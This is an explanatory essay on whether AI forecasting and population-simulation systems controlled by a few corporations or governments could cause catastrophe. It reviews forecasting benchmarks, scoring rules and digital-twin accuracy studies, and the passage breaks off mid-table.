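# Do predictive simulation systems controlled by a few actors pose a catastrophic risk?

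## The claim and the premises it needs

Predictive simulation systems are computer systems that forecast or simulate real events, people or societies to inform decisions. Weather models are one example, but the recent interest is in systems that use language models to estimate the probabilities of world events or to simulate members of the public. The worry is that a few corporations or governments will control the best of these systems, and that their control could cause a catastrophe.

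Mild versions of these systems already exist. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes Echo, an app for civil servants. An officer pastes in a draft announcement and reads the reactions of several synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Echo bases its respondents on transcripts of real focus groups. On a sample announcement of a $2 billion wage subsidy, the synthetic small-business owner objected to cost and regulatory burden, while the "critical intellectual" asked what would change when the three years of funding ended. The company Artificial Societies offers a more targeted product, with networks of AI personas that represent sitting regulators, senior civil servants and legislators' staff. It presents secrecy as an advantage, since a client can test a confidential position without any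 real person seeing it.

Suppose one government has a far better version of these systems and nobody else has anything close. Before raising fuel prices, it simulates the population's response a few thousand times. Before arresting an opposition organiser, it simulates the arrest on a Monday and on a Friday, with and without a rumour about the organiser's finances the week before, and picks the combination that brings the fewest people onto the streets. The organiser's supporters do not see the hundreds of simulated arrests that went worse for the government, and they have no simulation of their own to predict what the government will do.

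That case is invented. We need some definitions to judge how far it is from the real cases, because "the system can predict what people will do" can mean several different abilities.

### Forecasts, simulations and causes

A forecast assigns a probability to a specific future event, such as a 30% chance that the finance minister resigns by June. A simulation runs a model forward step by step to show how a system might develop. Running a simulation many times can produce a forecast. If the minister resigns by June in 300 of 1,000 runs, the user can report a 30% chance, but that estimate is only as reliable as the model.

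A conditional forecast, P(A|B), gives the probability of event A if event B happens. A causal forecast, P(A|do(B)), estimates what an action would change with everything else held fixed. The two are easy to confuse, and the government with the organiser needs the causal one.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines people betting on the risk of nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They will allow for the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. They will also reason that a president who orders a no-fly zone is probably in a belligerent mood and may do other dangerous things. Both considerations raise the conditional forecast, but only the danger of shooting is an effect of the no-fly zone. Health data have the same problem. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year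 as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes what Dynomight concludes from this about betting markets, and holds that the bets and the decision only need to use the same conditional. But in 2013 Hanson had warned that such prices go wrong when the decision maker knows things the bettors do not. A government that runs its own private system avoids part of that problem because it knows its own reasons for acting, but the part that comes from the historical record remains. *From algorithms to action*, an article on medical prediction models, explains that a model that predicts how cancer patients will fare assumes that doctors go on choosing treatments as they always have. If the hospital changes its treatments because of the model, the conditions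 under which the model was accurate no longer hold. A government that has never arrested a popular organiser faces the same problem if it uses its system to decide whether to arrest one.

More accurate prediction is not enough to show what an action would cause. *Everything Is Prediction* (Polson, Sokolov and Soyer, 2026) argues enthusiastically that most of modern machine learning amounts to prediction, but it also says that no amount of accuracy on fresh data turns P(A|B), the probability of A when B is observed, into P(A|do(B)), the probability of A when someone brings B about. That takes an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. Governments have always wanted to know what their actions will cause. *Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) points out that every law and spending programme already rests on a model, stated or unstated, of its effects.

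Controlling an outcome takes more than a forecast, even a good causal one. A captain can use a tide table to find out when the harbour will be deep enough, but can't use it to change the depth. If only one captain has the table, that captain can sail while the others wait, an advantage that may be worth a fortune. An engineer might correctly forecast that a barrage would keep the upper estuary a metre lower, but somebody still has to own the land, pay for the barrage and get permission to build it.

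### Scoring a forecast

Since one forecast can be right by luck, claims that a system predicts well rest on scores over many. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
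|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank raises interest rates in March | 90% | Happens (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The transport minister resigns by Easter | 70% | Does not happen (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Dockworkers strike before the summer | 20% | Does not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. Someone who said 50% each time would get 0.25. Someone who rounded the original forecasts to certainties (100%, 100%, 0%) would get 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% for all three events.

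Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not play by writing down something other than what they thought. The algebra shows why this one works. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Stating q = p removes the squared term, and nothing the forecaster writes down removes the rest. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.)

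Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and three events are far too few to tell. Among 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, which is poor calibration. But good calibration is easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they generally gave rain a higher probability on the occasions when it fell.

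The score averages over all the questions and barely changes when a system misjudges a rare event. If the true chance of a war this year is 1%, a system that forecasts 0% adds only 0.0001 to its expected score on that question. A system can therefore have an excellent average and still be wrong about the events that matter most to an argument about catastrophe.

### Who counts as a few, and what counts as a catastrophe

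"A few actors" means a handful of corporations or states that decide what goes into the system, who may ask it what, and who sees the best answers, while no outsider can build or buy an equal system. The number of users doesn't matter, since a company could sell forecasts to a million customers and still qualify if it kept a stronger model for itself. Secrecy is not always the owner's best policy. Mulgan notes that governments came to see shared intelligence about the economy or public health as sometimes much more valuable than secret intelligence.

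"Catastrophe" needs more care, because automated prediction and decision systems can do serious damage that falls far short of one. Policy Options' *Carney's AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) points to immigration errors and social-assistance breakdowns in the early use of automated systems. Losing its income this way may be the worst thing that ever happens to a family, but it is still ordinary serious harm, in the sense that appeals, courts, journalists and elections can stop it, even if too late for some of the people hurt.

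A global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, devastates vast numbers of people across much of the world, but humanity might still recover from it. Lock-in is an arrangement of power that the people living under it can no longer undo. It can come about without violence, and it becomes catastrophic when it covers a large part of humanity. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) reserve the term "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopian society.

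The most careful sorting of these outcomes is in a failure-mode analysis from October 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate recoverable disasters from three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but have lost any realistic means of steering their future. They then divide the probability of reaching one of these endpoints in two:

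P(endpoint) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(endpoint without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint once C has happened. The last term covers futures in which nothing collapses but people gradually hand over authority until they cannot take it back. The formula has no numbers in it, and it is more a way to organise the possibilities than evidence about them. It does guard against the common mistake of assuming that a world without a visible disaster must be safe.

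Lock-in by a small ruling group does not fit neatly into this scheme. If forty people hold all of humanity's influence, humanity has not lost it, but the practical result for everyone else is the same as if it had. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how an assessment should treat the distribution of influence among people.

Permanence is also much harder to show than severity. The fact that a regime has lasted thirty years does not prove that it will last forever. Anyone who predicts lock-in has to explain why every way of ending it would remain blocked, and describing how bad life would be under it does not explain that.

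### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place, and a reader has to assemble it from several authors who were mostly writing about something else. The philosopher Carissa Véliz treats forecasts as instruments of power, a thesis that the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* sums up. The columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, finds the prospect of highly accurate forecasts from systems run by the world's most powerful companies "not wholly reassuring". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could let small groups concentrate power, perhaps irreversibly, though prediction is a minor item on their list of means. Put together, the argument runs:

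1. The system predicts important social or strategic outcomes much better than anyone else can.
2. Only a few actors have it.
3. Their advantage in prediction converts into power over others.
4. They use that power, or it miscarries, in a way that nobody can correct.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. A system might forecast elections very accurately, but a freely downloadable model might match it within months. A hedge fund might keep an unmatched system to itself for years and gain only great wealth. A government might gain power from its simulations, abuse it, and still be voted out at the next election.

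The first premise concerns the owner's accuracy relative to everyone else's. High accuracy is neither necessary for an edge, since rivals may be guessing, nor sufficient, since they may be equally accurate. The kind of outcome the system predicts also matters. Skill at forecasting interest-rate decisions is worth money, but the government in the invented case needs to know how a particular crowd will respond to a particular arrest. That requires a causal forecast about an action the government may never have taken before.

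Sienicki and Sienicki treat effective power as depending on cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, and on the institutions and controls around all of these. Good prediction improves only cognitive capability. The best simulator in the world might therefore add a good deal more to the power of an interior ministry, which already has police, than to that of a research laboratory, which has none.

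Their analysis is also the clearest objection to inferring catastrophe directly from control by a few actors. They accept that surveillance, prediction and persuasion may expand the influence of whoever controls the systems, but they hold that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment. A proposed pathway has to show how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, with separate evidence for each step. They add that spreading powerful systems widely is not automatically safe either. This standard of proof is not an estimate of how likely the outcome is, but it is the right standard because the final premise is where a story can most easily be mistaken for evidence.

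The argument needs all four premises, and the chance that they all hold can be much lower than the chance that any one does. If, for illustration, each premise has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four hold with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 80% each, the figure is 41%. A person can therefore find every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion improbable. Even so, a 6% chance of permanent lock-in would be a very large risk by the standards of other technologies. The premises must also all hold over the same period, so if rivals catch up in a year, the owner has to turn the lead into a lasting advantage within that year.

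### The version that needs no accuracy

A second argument does not need the opening premise, because in it the system is wrong about something important and people trust it anyway. A defence ministry might believe a simulation that wrongly shows the other side backing down. Several governments and banks might rely on forecasts from the same supplier and all make the same mistake in the same week. Engineers call this second case common-mode failure, in which a shared weakness makes many things fail at once, without any of them causing the others to fail.

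For this version to hold, people must trust the system enough to stop relying on other sources of judgement, its error must affect a decision with very large consequences, and the harm must spread faster than anyone can notice and reverse it. Requiring an official to approve the result may not help much because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, approval becomes a formality when the reviewer lacks usable evidence, enough time, or the authority to refuse. Having few suppliers increases the risk by making errors more alike, but a single user making a high-stakes decision could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

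Warnings on the product offer some protection. GovTech Singapore tells officers that Echo's personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions", and that treating a simulated reaction as evidence of public opinion is a misuse of the tool. But users may forget such a warning after a system has been right many times in a row.

Showing that a system forecasts badly weakens the argument from decisive advantage, but it strengthens the argument from misplaced trust if people keep relying on the system anyway. A sceptic who shows that social simulations are unreliable has therefore answered only the first argument. Those who believe the risk is catastrophic cannot use both arguments about the same decision, because the system either predicted the outcome or got it wrong. They can claim that a system is right often enough on everyday questions to earn trust and then fails on a rare one, and that its Brier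 score would have given almost no warning of that failure.

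## How well AI systems forecast events

The argument from decisive advantage starts with accuracy. Most of the public evidence on accuracy comes from contests between AI systems and superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Harford recounts that Tetlock spent years collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and reported in 2005 that they barely beat chance. The superforecasters he described ten years later were a small group who did much better, so they are a demanding standard for AI systems.

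### From question to probability

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through research in stages. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) outlines the stages of a leading system from the company Cassi AI.

If someone asks the system whether a country's finance minister will resign by June, it first generates smaller questions, such as how often finance ministers there leave early and whether a budget vote is due, along with search queries for each. It retrieves current material and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated, so that a scandal under the previous government doesn't affect the forecast. Several models then each produce a forecast with their reasoning, for example 8%, 12% and 31%. Another language model analyses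 the reasoning behind all three and produces the final probability. If the 31% came from a misread article, the final answer might be close to 10%.

Averaging forecasts from several models helps because their errors partly cancel. The squared error of the average forecast, meaning the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. If two models give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625.

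Much simpler set-ups also work. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs basic bots that receive the question, its exact rules and a summary of the news. Metaculus prompts the model to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to yes and one that leads to no. It also tells the model to lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a well-designed program around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

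In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also from July 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance after using 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

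The clearest advantage AI systems have over human forecasters is speed. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he mentions that Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Even if a system is no more accurate than a good team of people, its owner can ask it thousands of questions that nobody would have paid the team to answer.

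### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from ongoing data series such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Market questions more often require judgement about something that has never happened before.

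By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy on the whole test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, though they don't prove parity, because a test with too few questions could also fail to detect a difference.

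Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. AI had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The institute gives less weight to dataset questions because they suit machines, which can look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things have happened.

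AI systems that match superforecasters are still far from perfect forecasters. Harford explains that a forecaster who was certain and right every time would score 100 on the benchmark's index, and one who always said 50% would score 50. In autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that went on to happen and 31.1% to every event that did not.

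By that measure, superforecasters are 38% of the way from always answering 50% to perfect prediction. The index uses the square root of the Brier score, which makes the remaining distance look longer. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.10, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so superforecasters remove about 60% of that error. Neither percentage measures how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

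The comparison relies on forecasts that 39 superforecasters made once, on 21 July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that more human forecasts were coming.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but randomised trials support its point about teams. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* argued that the benchmark instead favours the superforecasters,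 because it compares the median of a crowd of them with a single AI system. Both objections are fair, and nobody has measured which matters more.

A more serious problem is that entrants answering the market questions see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and that price is already a decent forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that anyone who submitted it unchanged would score 70.93 on the market half of the index. In August 2026 the superforecasters scored about 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price would have.

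Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market's later price, on the day the forecasts were due. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing better. Other people had singled them out before the analysis, so Dominus treats their uncorrected results as evidence that each had a real but small edge over the market, of about 0.02 on the Brier score.

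The benchmark's own comparison models scored 68.1 on market questions when they were given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than saying 50% every time. These models lack the search tools of a system like Cassi's, and Dominus had no equivalent comparison for outside entries, so Cassi's score may fall much less without a price. But a government deciding whether to arrest an opposition organiser has no market price to start from, and the headline scores do not show how well any system would forecast without one.

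Good Judgment makes a similar complaint about a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system in that test matched the market, but its written rationales relied on market trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01, and the Brier score heavily penalizes a forecast of 100% when it is wrong.

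### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by having people and bots forecast in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then groups the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and uses each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chooses the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot make the team through luck on the shared questions.

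A score of zero means the teams were level, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead. The scoring is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, lists every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
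|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams could easily produce such a gap by chance. Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

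Combining forecasts explains part of the difference between the team and individual results. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots removes the benefit, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The spring bots trailed the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, but there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 continuous numerical ones.

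The Metaculus Cup is a looser test, with around fifty questions a season. It is mainly a human tournament, and bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of a Preseen bot. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading with about 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published in November, lists the Cup and ForecastBench among the contests where AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

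Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and de Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match. Midway through the summer, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's strongest bots had fallen to fortieth.

These contests give slightly different results because they measure different things. ForecastBench compares the best single systems with people who last forecast in 2024, and half its questions give machines an advantage. FutureEval uses human professionals who can use this year's tools, but it also lets the machines compete as a team. The Cup has many strong bots among its entrants, so one can reach the top partly by chance.

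The scoring rules differ as well. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance instead of 10% loses an extra 230 points under Metaculus's logarithmic rule, but does only 0.17 worse on a Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. A usually accurate bot that occasionally makes an overconfident mistake will therefore look worse under Metaculus's rule than under Brier scoring. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters now perform too similarly to tell which are better.

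### A ceiling near human level

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that AI can far surpass people only at tasks where human limitations are severe, such as chess. They think much of the error in forecasting is irreducible, meaning that even the best possible model could not remove it with the information available, and that trained people are already close to the lowest achievable error.

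Alexander usually disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, but he admits he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test. Bots have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and at that rate they should be well past the best humans by mid-2027. If they level off at human level instead, Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right about persuasion and other skills. Alexander expects to have a fair idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. In a later reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten, he agreed that forecasting must have some limit, but thought it unclear whether the limit is close to today's best or far beyond it.

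Human scores cannot settle the dispute over how accurate forecasts can get, since ten professionals may agree because they have used all the information in the evidence or because they all overlook the same things. The FutureEval results do not settle it either, since a bot team whose score rises from −20 to nearly zero might be approaching the limit or might be about to overtake the professionals.

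The prediction would be refuted if bots clearly outperformed a trained team on geopolitical questions over several seasons, with the team limited to simple tools. This limit matters because top forecasters already use AI for research, as de Neufville notes. If the professionals improve along with the models, the gap between them could stay near zero even if there is no ceiling.

The number of questions also limits how small a lead can be detected. In spring 2026 the 99 shared questions left an uncertainty of about 3.6 points either way, which shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A five-point bot lead would probably show within a season, but confirming a one-point lead would take around 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons at the same pace. The two sides could disagree about whether a lead that small satisfies "meaningfully", so they should agree on a margin in advance.

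If the ceiling on accuracy is real, a rival with a good human team could match the owner of the best system on any question important enough to justify the expense. The owner could still forecast faster and on more questions. This may partly explain why some makers of AI forecasters report large trading profits even though their systems are not clearly more accurate than the best human forecasters.

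### Conditional and causal questions

These contests mostly test plain forecasts, not the conditional and causal ones that decision makers need. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed unable to fully handle the concept of a condition. Experts told Alexander that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

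Causal questions are harder still, though a machine may be able to approach them given enough time. A hypothetical election illustrates the difficulty. Before the election, the economy is equally likely to be weak or sound. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is sound. A recession follows in 50% of the weak cases and 10% of the sound ones, whoever wins. The conditional forecasts then give a 37% chance of recession after an opposition victory and 20% after a government victory, even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

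To remove the illusion, the forecaster estimates the chance of recession separately for a weak and a sound economy, and weights each by how likely that economy was before the election:

P(A|do(B)) = Σ P(A|B, z) × P(z)

Here A is the recession, B is the victory and z is the state of the economy beforehand. The formula gives a 30% chance of a recession whichever candidate wins. It is correct if z includes every common cause of A and B, and in real elections there are many. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a panel of people about, but an AI forecaster can work through them all at a higher cost.

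Extra computing can't make up for a common cause that nobody thought to include, and some of the 1,024 combinations will never have occurred. At least one company already tries something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works.

It is hard to test how well an AI system predicts the effect of an action, because history runs only once. If a government arrests an organiser, nobody can observe what would have happened that week without the arrest. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game and play it forward many times to see how often an event occurs, such as the fall of a certain city. They can then reload the same save, change one thing, such as whether war is declared, and play it forward many times again. The difference between the two sets of games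 is the true causal effect of the change, which they can compare with an AI system's estimate.

The real world is harder to forecast than a strategy game, so a good score in *Freeciv* would not show that a system can predict the effects of a real policy. The experiment is meant to measure only how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Alexander sees no obvious reason why that loss should differ between the game and the real world. A sceptic could answer that the game, unlike politics, has fixed rules and a limited set of possible moves.

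### Distant events and AI itself

Most long-range forecasts have not been scored. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May, but no one can score the forecast about respiratory infections until 2040. FutureSearch, Preseen and the human superforecaster agreed closely on that question, which is only mildly reassuring because all three may have relied on the same published evidence and made the same mistake.

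Unusual events raise the same difficulty. Alexander asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided that the question was too far from what the systems are good at. He admits that this looks bad, because he expects other people to distrust AI forecasts for poor reasons. He may be right, because success on elections and interest rates is weak evidence of how a system will do on an event with no close precedent.

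Forecasters' best-documented weakness is predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one, and Alexander counts the forecast as a miss. One such miss proves little, since 5% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen. But he reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are unlikely to be luck. He adds that some experts don't accept that there is a problem.

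Predictions of when AI will match the top human forecasters have varied just as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute recounts two made before the 2026 results. The election forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10–15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which was much closer.

Favouring the status quo may be part of the explanation. Metaculus instructs its bots to do this, and it works well on most questions, but it will tend to produce forecasts that are too low in a field where the status quo lasts only a few months. A company or government with the best forecasting system would want to know how soon its rivals will catch up, which is a question about AI progress.

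## How closely simulated people and societies match real ones

The forecasting contests score a system on how well it predicts whether stated events will happen. With a simulated population, the user instead puts a question or a piece of news to many synthetic respondents and counts their answers. This seems to suit the government in the invented case, because it can test how the respondents react to news of the organiser's arrest before arresting him or her. How useful the result is depends on how closely the respondents resemble real people.

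### From voter types to digital twins

The Simulmatics Corporation built an early simulation of American voters for the Democrats before the 1960 presidential election. Its researchers sorted respondents from more than 100,000 old opinion poll interviews into 480 types of voter, such as lower-income white Catholic women in eastern cities who supported the Democrats, and stored each type's answers on 52 issues. The party wanted to know what would happen if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism became a bitter public issue. No earlier poll could show that directly, so the researchers wrote their own rules for how Protestant Democrats and Catholic Republicans would react. Across the states outside the South, the simulated results had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is none. This was impressive given that the polls were all at least two years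 old, but states' voting habits change slowly and would have produced part of the match anyway.

Around the same time, Orrin Clotworthy, a CIA officer, speculated about using computers to predict human behaviour for intelligence work. The most ambitious plan came in 2011, when the physicist Dirk Helbing and a large group of European researchers proposed FuturICT, which was to include a "Living Earth Simulator" of the world's social and economic systems. They sought €1 billion over ten years from the European Union, but in 2013 it chose two other projects.

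Simulations of this kind needed somebody to write down rules for how people behave. Language models offered a way to avoid this, because they are trained on a vast amount of text by and about people. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small virtual town with 25 agents, all running on the same language model but with different written descriptions. The program keeps a log of what happens around each agent. At every step it selects the entries that are recent, important and relevant, and has the model generate what a person with that description and those memories would do next. When two agents talk, the conversation goes into both logs, so news can spread from one agent to another. The researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days word spread, and five of the twelve invited agents turned up. The researchers evaluated the agents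 by having people rate how believable they were, and did not compare the town with a real one.

In 2024, Park's group used transcripts of two-hour interviews to make digital twins of more than 1,000 real people, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). In this field, a digital twin is a synthetic respondent that copies one particular person.

### How to build a population

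The simplest synthetic respondent is a short description in a prompt. The builder instructs a language model to answer a survey question as, say, a 45-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree and a household income of $60,000. To represent a whole state, the builder also needs the right mix of such people. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the survey company Verasight describes using a table of 21 million combinations of traits, with an estimate of how many people share each one. Verasight drew 1,000 descriptions per state from the table and had a language model estimate how each person would vote.

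A digital twin needs much more text. For each twin, Peng and colleagues gave the model about 128,000 characters of one person's answers to more than 500 questions, on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. People spent an average of 145 minutes answering them, and the model receives all the answers before every new question. Other builders start from behavioural records. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* advertises twins that rest on "real, observed behavioral data" and reports an average error of 3.3 percentage points against published surveys, but this is the vendor's own figure and concerns overall averages.

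Simulating a large population in detail takes a lot of computation. Putting one question to 400,000 twins, each described in 128,000 characters, means processing about 51 billion characters. If the twins also talk to each other for a hundred rounds, the total is at least a hundred times larger. A method that needs less computation is to ask the model once for each type of person and give everyone of that type the same answer, much as Simulmatics did. This allows a very large population to be simulated quickly, but it leaves out disagreement between people of the same type.

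Investors have put a lot of money into both approaches. Simile, a company based on Park's 2024 research, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health used 400,000 of these twins to look for ways of persuading patients to keep taking their medication. Simile's other clients include Deloitte and Wealthfront, a finance app. Simile claims 85–99% accuracy and wants to model all eight billion people on earth. Two-hour interviews with everyone would take 16 billion hours, so such a model would presumably have to rely on much less detailed records for most people. Aaru, which focuses on large populations of agents, reached a headline valuation of $1 billion in December 2025.

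Accuracy claims like Simile's are hard to interpret without knowing how the company calculated them. The 85% that Park's group reported in 2024 was a *relative* accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when asked again. Another research team reported 88% for Twin-2K-500, a public data set of more than 2,000 people. The twins' plain accuracy there was 72%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Dividing by that figure is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than the person it simulates. But the relative figure doesn't show how well a model would do if it knew nothing about the person.

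### Copies of individuals

Peng and colleagues tested how closely simulated twins match the people they are modeled on. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 different people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share a news article to the likelihood of applying for a job. The researchers compared each person's answers with their twin's answers to the same questions. They had registered the studies, the outcomes and the basic measures of performance in advance.

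Their accuracy measure is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

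| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

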